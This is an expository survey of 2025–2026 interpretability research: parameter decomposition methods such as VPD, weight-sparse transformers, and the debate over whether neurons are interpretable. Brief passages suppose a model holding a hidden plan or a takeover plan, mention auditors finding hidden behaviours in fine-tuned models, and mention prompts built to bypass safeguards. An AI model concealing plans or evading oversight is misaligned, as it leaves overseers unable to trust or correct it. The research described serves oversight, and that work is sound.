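Parameter decomposition assumes that a network doesn't use all the information it has stored on every input. If the network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps in neurons scattered over several layers, a single vector of weights, called a component, should hold that fact. Removing the component should affect the output only where the network uses the fact. The method therefore tries to use few components for each input. It also tries to keep each component simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

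Attribution-based parameter decomposition dates from January 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the network's output, keeps only the components with the highest estimates, and trains those to reproduce the output on their own. Two other terms in the loss push the components to add up to the network's weights and to be simple. The method recovered the known parts of three toy networks with only small errors. One network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and another spreads its functions over several layers.

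However, each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components would need a thousand times its memory. Researchers also had to choose how many components to keep active, and the gradient estimates were only approximate. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with small pieces of single weight matrices. It also replaced the fixed number of active components with a learned function that predicts which pieces matter for each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). To train this function, the researchers weakened the supposedly unnecessary pieces by random amounts and checked whether the output changed. Other researchers applied the method to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody decomposed a whole language model until the adversarial version of the method in May 2026.

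### The three features again

The small network that stores three features in two hidden coordinates shows what a good division of the weights looks like. Its weight matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose we split $W$ by hidden coordinate, so that each piece keeps one row and has zeros in the other. Feature 1 needs only the piece with the top row, because its entry in the bottom row is zero. Features 2 and 3 need both pieces. An input with a single feature therefore needs $(1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3$ pieces on average.

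If we split $W$ by feature instead, so that each piece keeps one column, each input with a single active feature needs exactly one piece. This split has three pieces, although the matrix has only two rows. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, would give at most two.

When features 1 and 2 occur together, the network uses the two pieces of its weights it already has for them. A sparse autoencoder could lower its penalty by adding a fourth latent for this pair. But a fourth piece of the weights reserved for the pair would have to add nothing to the hidden coordinates when either feature occurs alone, and because matrix multiplication is linear, it would then also add nothing when both occur. In a toy network of this kind, Braun and colleagues found one component for each feature.

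### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose part of a network multiplies a number by a weight of 1, and a researcher splits this weight into three pieces that add up to it: 1, 1 and −1. For an input of 1, the first piece alone gives the right output. The second and third pieces look unnecessary because they cancel each other out, so removing both changes nothing. But removing only the third piece raises the output to 2, and removing only the second lowers it to 0.

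A method that allowed such splits could produce parts that the network doesn't have. It could mark the first piece as necessary in texts about physics and the second as necessary in texts about cooking, although the network uses the same weight for both. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the method creates a separate piece for every training input that gives the right output on that input. These pieces would only form a lookup table, but each would still pass a test that removes all the others at once.

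They therefore require the output to stay the same when researchers remove any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly. The split into 1, 1 and −1 fails this test. The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input, and another explains it on a second input, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition, step by step

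Nobody can test every combination, so the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for the most damaging ones. Training repeats these steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$. Each subcomponent has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction $V_c$ and writes a single direction $U_c$. On activations $h$ it contributes $(V_c \cdot h)\,U_c$. Whatever the sum misses goes into a remainder, $\Delta$.
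2. Run the network on a batch of text and pass its activations to a second network, the causal importance function. For every subcomponent at every token, this function computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent, and 0 means that one can remove it safely.
3. For every subcomponent at every token, pick a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and compute the mask $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$.
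4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add them up, and run the network with the resulting weights. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g$ is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder always has $g = 0$, so the network must be able to do without it.
5. Compare the predictions with those of the original network, then adjust the subcomponents and the causal importance function to lower the loss.

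The loss has five terms:

$$L = \tfrac12 L_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{stoch}} + 2\times10^{-4} L_{\text{imp}} + 10^{-4} L_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7} L_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure how much the masks change the predictions. For $L_{\text{stoch}}$, the numbers $r$ are random. For $L_{\text{adv}}$, an optimiser searches for the values of $r$ that damage the predictions most. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial term because, when decompositions were trained with random masks alone, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the predictions worse than random guesses.

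The importance term keeps the number of necessary subcomponents small. With $N$ tokens in the batch, it is

$$L_{\text{imp}} = \frac1N \sum_c s_c, \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} |g_c|^p$$

where $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the sum becomes more like a simple count.

The frequency term deals with subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. A matrix of rank one can still do this, for example by handling one job when $V_c \cdot h$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The term is

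$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac1N \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

If one subcomponent is fully necessary on 100 tokens, half for one job and half for another, splitting it in two leaves the importance sum at 100 but lowers the frequency sum from $100\log_2 101 \approx 666$ to $2 \times 50\log_2 51 \approx 567$. The last term, $L_{\Delta}$, is the average squared size of the remainder's entries. It has a large coefficient because errors in single weights are tiny.

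A decomposition shouldn't be expected to withstand the adversarial search completely. A network in superposition may contain many circuits that are idle on a given input but still add a little positive or negative noise, which normally mostly cancels out. An optimiser that removed only the negative contributions could make the noise add up and change the output, even though none of those circuits matters for that input. When the team evaluates a decomposition, it therefore has the optimiser use the same $r$ for a subcomponent throughout a batch, which favours flaws that affect many inputs. How robust a decomposition should be is still an open question.

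### A 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents but no remainder, and 2.94 with only the necessary ones. The original had reached that level after about 12 percent of its training, so the increase represents a lot of lost ability. Adversarial masks did much more damage. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps, while setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Many combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore still important.

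The team compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With the usual training for each method, VPD increased the loss less at the same sparsity, whichever way the team counted active units. But VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD was no longer clearly better.

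A different advantage remained. In one version of the test, each transcoder receives the original model's activations, and in another it receives activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss increased:

| Units | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
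| Separate transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained together evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors. This gave good predictions in the setting they were trained for, but it had little to do with what each MLP computes. For understanding how the model works, VPD's stability is more useful than the best score in any one column.

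To compare how easy subcomponents and transcoder latents were to interpret, the team gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the team ignored causal importances below 0.1, but much worse when the team included them.

VPD also seems to avoid the feature splitting that occurs in larger sparse autoencoders. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed about the same. The team also compared small dictionaries with larger ones, and found that 57 percent of separate transcoder latents in the small dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of VPD subcomponents. This second result is weaker evidence, because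 subcomponents from different runs are rarely similar enough to count as matches at all.

### Attention across several heads

A VPD subcomponent can extend across all the heads in a layer, which helps researchers to isolate computations that several heads share. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations at two positions, the score with which head $h$ attends from $i$ to $j$ is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

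$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_j)$$

Here $U^h$ is the part of a write direction that belongs to head $h$, and the formula leaves out a rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens. A researcher can pick one pair and see what it contributes in every head.

In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that are necessary on almost every token. Together they make several heads attend to the last few tokens. Ablating this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query subcomponents had little effect. One head in this layer looks like a previous-token head, but it puts only about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and other heads also attend to that token.

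The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Through this pair, different heads attend to boundaries at different distances. By contrast, another query subcomponent, which makes verbs such as "is" attend back to "it" or "there", lies mainly in one head, with a smaller part in a second. These results are consistent with the head being a useful unit for some computations and a misleading one for others.

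### Six subcomponents or 150

The team also used VPD to trace circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team searched for a small circuit by removing everything else at once, and found one with six subcomponents. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two use the verb to make a pronoun more likely. The circuit alone gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does.

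Under adversarial masks, the same circuit of six subcomponents gave "her" a probability below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, but even these gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 in the same test. The six are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that promote other words. Some of the 150 may have been kept only because masks adjusted to a single prompt can exploit noise.

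Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, in which researchers usually removed everything outside a circuit at once. Wang and colleagues had seen a related problem in GPT-2 small, where a simpler circuit scored better on faithfulness than the fuller one.

### An edit to emoticons

If subcomponents are parts of the weights, researchers should be able to change a behaviour by changing one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face without changing how it treats colons in ordinary text, so they replaced the subcomponent's write direction with one that promotes the letter "o".

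The team chose emoticons for the edit because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them. The edit had the intended effect, with some side effects. LoRA fine-tuning on 10 examples did better than the edit on side effects in the surrounding text but worse on side effects elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The edit needed no examples of the new behaviour, which could be useful when such examples are scarce, but the decomposition it relied on took 400,000 training steps.

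### Larger models and a rival method

VPD takes a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions in the report, its causal importance function has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD also needs retuning for each new model. The decomposition collapses if the importance penalty is too high, and too many subcomponents are necessary at once if it is too low.

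Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single matrices from larger models. A language model had to find the odd one out among five texts, where chance accuracy is 20 percent. Its accuracy for VPD was 37 percent on GPT-2 small, 20 percent on Gemma 2 2B and 22 percent on Qwen 3 8B. Ignoring low causal importances had helped in the small model, but it left the scores for the larger models near chance.

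Their own method, which trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of subcomponents together, scored 68, 62 and 57 percent. Each latent switches one subcomponent on or off, and the active subcomponents have to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so training doesn't depend on signals from the end of the network. On Qwen, removing subcomponents that strongly affected a chosen property of the activations concentrated the change on that property 6.7 times as well as removing the same number at random. For VPD the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

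These results suggest that VPD works poorly at scale, but they come from a rival team's training runs, and VPD is sensitive to tuning. The two methods also have different goals. Cao and colleagues leave out the terms that make the pieces add up to the weights and keep the output stable when unneeded pieces are removed independently. They found that these terms had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. But without these terms, there is less reason to think that the pieces are parts of the original network. In their framework, a transcoder even counts as a kind of parameter decomposition, and transcoders did well in several of their tests.

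Cao and colleagues applied their method to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found familiar mechanisms. In the indirect object circuit, one head reduces later attention to the repeated name. They found a query and a key subcomponent that contribute strongly to this head's attention, and removing the pair from the weights largely suppressed that attention. Other subcomponents were too general. For example, one represented "a token after a name", but the known circuit requires "the token after John".

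### Penalties, clustering and uniqueness

VPD's results depend on its penalties, as those of sparse autoencoders do. VPD uses rank and frequency as proxies for simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a computation is. The subcomponents also describe only the matrices, not the nonlinearities between them. If two subcomponents write to the same MLP neurons, the effect of one can depend on whether the other is active. The team's circuit diagrams reduce each interaction of this kind to a single number that holds only for the prompt being analyzed.

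A full parameter component may also need to combine subcomponents from several matrices. The team groups subcomponents that are necessary at the same tokens, by looking for the grouping with the lowest cost

$$\sum_i s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which group $i$ is necessary, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. Larger groups make $k$ smaller, but they bring in more subcomponents each time. The result depends on $\alpha$, which the team did not tune carefully. The method also can't group subcomponents that act at different tokens, as the query and key parts of an induction head do. The team rarely used the groups because the single subcomponents were already readable. Most of the evidence from VPD is therefore about pieces of single matrices, and the larger components that the theory calls for remain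 mostly untested.

VPD also doesn't produce the same subcomponents on every run. The team repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. The measure for whole subcomponents is strict, since both directions have to match. But write directions were more consistent in transcoders trained the usual way, at 0.81 for separate transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Transcoders trained to match the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35, so VPD's low agreement may come partly from the way it is trained.

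Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. This would explain the disagreement but weaken the case for parameter components, because requiring the pieces to add up to the weights and survive removal in any combination was supposed to single out the network's own parts.

### Training networks with sparse weights

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to divide. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). During training they forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as many units as they could while maintaining performance on simple tasks, mostly involving Python code. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those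 in ordinary models with a similar loss.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this is small enough for a person to follow every connection. In an early MLP, one neuron detects that the opening mark is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which determines the model's answer.

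Gao and colleagues changed the network to suit a familiar unit, the neuron, as Anthropic had done with its SoLU models, but their change also made the connections between neurons readable. At a given size, sparser weights make a model less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also far less efficient to train than ordinary ones. To explain an existing model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps between the activations of the two. Their results with this method are preliminary, and it again raises the question of whether the readable model computes its answers in the same way as the original, a question that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

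## The return to neurons and the turn away from a basic unit, 2025 to 2026

Gao and colleagues had to train a special kind of network to get readable circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, found small neuron circuits in an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, without changing it. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons because researchers had often measured the wrong numbers and then ranked them with a noisy method.

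### Before the down projection

Marks and colleagues found that SAE latents gave much smaller circuits than neurons did, but their "neurons" included the coordinates of each MLP's output. These coordinates are computed after the matrix $W_2$, called the down projection, has mixed the real neurons together. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a$ times one column of $W_2$ to the output, so a single active neuron changes almost every output coordinate (there are 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A circuit that has to list output coordinates will look large even if only one neuron is responsible for the effect.

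Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from the activations before the down projection with circuits built from the outputs. They tested subject-verb agreement using sentences from four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each template, they scored every node on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring nodes, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. A neuron at two tokens counted as two nodes. The circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs, and using activations removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents.

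### A better way to rank neurons

The rest of the gap came from the scores. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_g \cdot h)\,(w_u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. Gradients can be misleading here. At $z = -1.28$ the SiLU function has a slope of zero, so a gradient gives this input no importance, although it contributes $-0.28$ to the product. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, the averaging over ten points that Marks and colleagues had relied on. It takes ten backward passes through the network, and the result can still be noisy in deep models.

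Their alternative, RelP, computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. It holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed at its current value, 0.22 in the example, so the contribution is $-1.28 \times 0.22 = -0.28$, which is exactly right. It also fixes the attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides. Where the network multiplies two quantities, it gives each of them half the credit. If $3 \times 2 = 6$, an ordinary gradient credits each factor with 6, for a total of 12, while RelP credits each with 3. The score for a node $v$ is

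$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x'$ is the paired sentence and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. This needs only one backward pass. The simplified copy serves only to rank the nodes, and the ablations that test the circuit use the original model.

With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits of SAE latents. Neurons also did well when ranked without the paired sentences, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

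Subject-verb agreement is an easy case, though, because the sentences follow templates and the metric compares only two verb forms. The nodes are all MLP neurons, so the circuit doesn't show how attention heads carry the subject's number to the verb. A list of 200 important neurons is also not yet an explanation. When Arora and colleagues tried to find the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

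They also repeated the experiment about Dallas and Austin, and their method found 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They hand-picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected, but changing those of the "state" group did not. Across 50 questions of this type, changing the strength of just one neuron in the group for naming a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

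The diagram shows only 23 hand-picked neurons and leaves out most of what the method found. But neurons have no reconstruction error, so nothing in the graph stands for computation that the units don't capture. Anyone proposing a new learned dictionary now has to show that it outperforms neurons, and Arora and colleagues complain that recent work on circuits had skipped this comparison.

For some latents, training a transcoder mostly rediscovered neurons that the model already had. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested how well a neuron's activation predicts when its matching transcoder latent is active. Given one token where the latent is active and one where it isn't, the typical neuron's activation correctly indicates which is which at least 97.7 percent of the time.

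### The V-shape neuron

Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay written at Goodfire. He had helped persuade the field that neurons were hard to read, through his work on *Zoom In* and on OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, which he started. In the essay, he argues that he and others misread the evidence.

His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the cat and car neuron. Looking at its images again for a single thing they might have in common, he decided it was a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that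 it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

These further cases are better evidence than the V shape in the original pictures, because people can find something in common between almost any two images. The essay's 30 October revision made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share, so it is not a pure shape detector.

Cammarata also revisited the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector spreads its signal over neurons that detect dogs. If the network were storing "car" in that combination of neurons, some later neuron should read it out. He now says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

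In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, and says weak tools made them look worse. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, but at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of those neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller networks would instead mix more unrelated things, so this is evidence against it as the explanation for this network. It doesn't refute the findings of Elhage and colleagues, whose small networks clearly use superposition, and a photograph classifier may have less need to store rare facts than a language model.

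### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires responses during training that are close to the ones it already has, and then responses close to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these responses would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

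Faulty tools can also make a neuron seem to have unrelated jobs. A neuron for the Titanic gave this impression until Cammarata noticed that in the seemingly unrelated cases it was often anticipating the word "boat". The tool had used only the text before each token. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another case from the essay, a neuron in a large language model that fired on "pr", on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses also contained "pr" words.

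### What the 90 percent counts

Cammarata's main figure for language models counts poles rather than neurons. A pole is one of the two signs a neuron's activation can take. In a gated MLP, the second factor, $w_u \cdot h$, can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. The two poles can have different effects because a negative activation adds the neuron's output vector with its sign reversed.

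From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Hindustan Times reports that in GPT-2 XL, about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

OpenAI's 2023 project had put the share of interpretable neurons in GPT-2 XL at 1.7 percent. That figure and the new ones of 70 or 90 percent measure different things, as thezvi also warns, so the difference between them does not show the size of the discovery. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons for which GPT-4's label accounted for more than half of the variance in activation. The new figures depend on a judgement about whether the things that activate a neuron belong together.

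A neuron can easily pass the new test and fail the old one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one particular word and otherwise fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The 2023 test used ten excerpts of 64 tokens, five of them chosen for high activations, so the word might occur 5 times in 640 tokens. A perfect label for the word then accounts for

$$\frac{0.0078 \times 0.9922 \times 10^2}{0.0078 \times 0.9922 \times 10^2 + 0.9922} \approx 0.44$$

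of the variance, which is below the threshold. Anyone who looked at the strong activations would say that the neuron has one job.

Counting by poles also raises the figure. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles, even though it represents two things. If 90 percent of poles are clean, between 80 and 90 percent of neurons have two clean poles, and the two poles of a neuron may still represent different things. This matters little for GPT-2 XL, whose nonlinearity lets activations fall only slightly below zero, so its 70 percent is the fairest comparison with 2023. The model is the same as in 2023, but the criterion and the tools have both changed, and nobody has separated their effects.

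Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. He says he kept a number only because early readers felt lost without one.

### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

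Others were harsher. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

The essay contains a partial answer to the complaint about loose definitions, which is that the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a method in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each time a neuron fires, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then group the firings that work in the same way and call each group a mode. Two inputs that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network processes them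 alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This is a better criterion than asking whether a list of passages feels coherent, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. Someone still has to decide how different two groups of firings must be to count as separate modes.

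The companion paper also tests descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. Using only a description, a language model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, as Huang and colleagues had pointed out about the 2023 labels. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

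All of this concerns strong activations, those above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. To show that weaker activations matter little, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent at every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, but they also kept every neuron in another expert that is always on. An independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when this expert is included. If one ranks all these neurons together, 12 percent are enough for the same loss.

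The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
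| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This helps quantify Nanda's worry about completeness. Even if every neuron had a clear one-line description, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would involve more than a quarter of a million neurons. Most would probably matter little for any one question, as the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement suggests. But a researcher who wants to rule something out, such as a hidden plan, can't safely look only at the neurons that matter for one question.

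The router may also partly explain why the neurons look clean. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends, and if those are already similar, a neuron will seem selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

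The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Researchers most need explanations in cases like these. Attribution graphs had already failed on one of them, the request for malware in scrambled text.

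### Telling recursive generalisation from superposition

Both theories allow one neuron to respond to several things, but they explain the grouping differently. Finding more neurons with a unifying theme won't show which explanation is right, because an inventive observer can find a theme for many arbitrary groups.

A blind comparison would help test recursive generalisation. One could make false pairs by swapping second jobs between neurons that seem to have two, then ask judges who don't know which pairs are real to rate how closely the jobs in each pair are related. The real pairs should score clearly higher than the false ones if recursive generalisation is right, and about the same if the network packs jobs into neurons arbitrarily. For the V-shape neuron, one could measure the response to plain V shapes without a cat or car, and to round-faced cats and blunt cars.

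Training the same network from several random seeds would also help distinguish superposition from recursive generalisation. Under superposition, many ways of packing concepts into neurons should be about equally good, so cats might share a neuron with cars in one run and with teapots in the next. Recursive generalisation predicts that the concepts that share a neuron will be related in every run. This prediction doesn't require the same neurons to recur across runs, and Gurnee and colleagues found that few do.

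If a feature is in superposition, the network must be able to recover it from a combination of neurons that each also do something else. The strongest test would be to remove the feature's contribution from all of those neurons together and check whether later computations that need it get worse. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 uses the car combination, but this result covers only one feature in one network.

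Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, give some evidence from neurons' outputs. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so they examined what that vector contributes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. But in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

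If neurons commonly carried unrelated features in superposition, one would expect them to write traces of the wrong feature much more often than that, with other neurons cancelling the error. The result counts against a simple version of the theory. But a method that reads out only the main concepts in a vector might miss weak traces, and superposition could rely on those. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually takes many neurons, most of them related to the fact, so a neuron can be readable without being the unit in which a model stores a fact.

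Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes had also outperformed SAE latents in this kind of comparison. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also need no extra training, an advantage over a dictionary that may have to be retrained for every new model.

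### Describing activations without a list of units

Other researchers stopped looking for a basic unit. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how disappointment with SAEs in 2024 and 2025 led the field to give up on finding one true technique.

One replacement is to have a language model read the activations. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues introduced activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher saves activations from the model under study, inserts them into the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens, and asks a question in ordinary English, such as what the model's secret word is. Researchers train the oracle on examples with known answers. The trained oracle could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model,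 even when the prompt did not contain it.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic developed in 2026, describe activations without being given a question. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second produces a reconstruction of the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of latents, so the description can use any words in the language.

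The descriptions can contain invented details. Reconstruction is a weak safeguard against them because the score applies to the text as a whole, so a description that gets the topic right but a name wrong may rebuild the vector almost as well as a correct one. Researchers also cannot ablate a sentence the way they ablate a neuron. To test a claim in the text, they have to find something in the network that corresponds to it, which again requires units. They also have to decide where to look when they choose a layer and a token.

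Two leading teams changed their priorities in line with this work. Google DeepMind's team, which had made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, set out what it called a pragmatic vision that December. The team would start from a safety problem instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would measure progress on tasks with checkable results and try simple methods, such as probing and prompting, before complicated ones. On this view, researchers can choose whichever unit is convenient for each problem.

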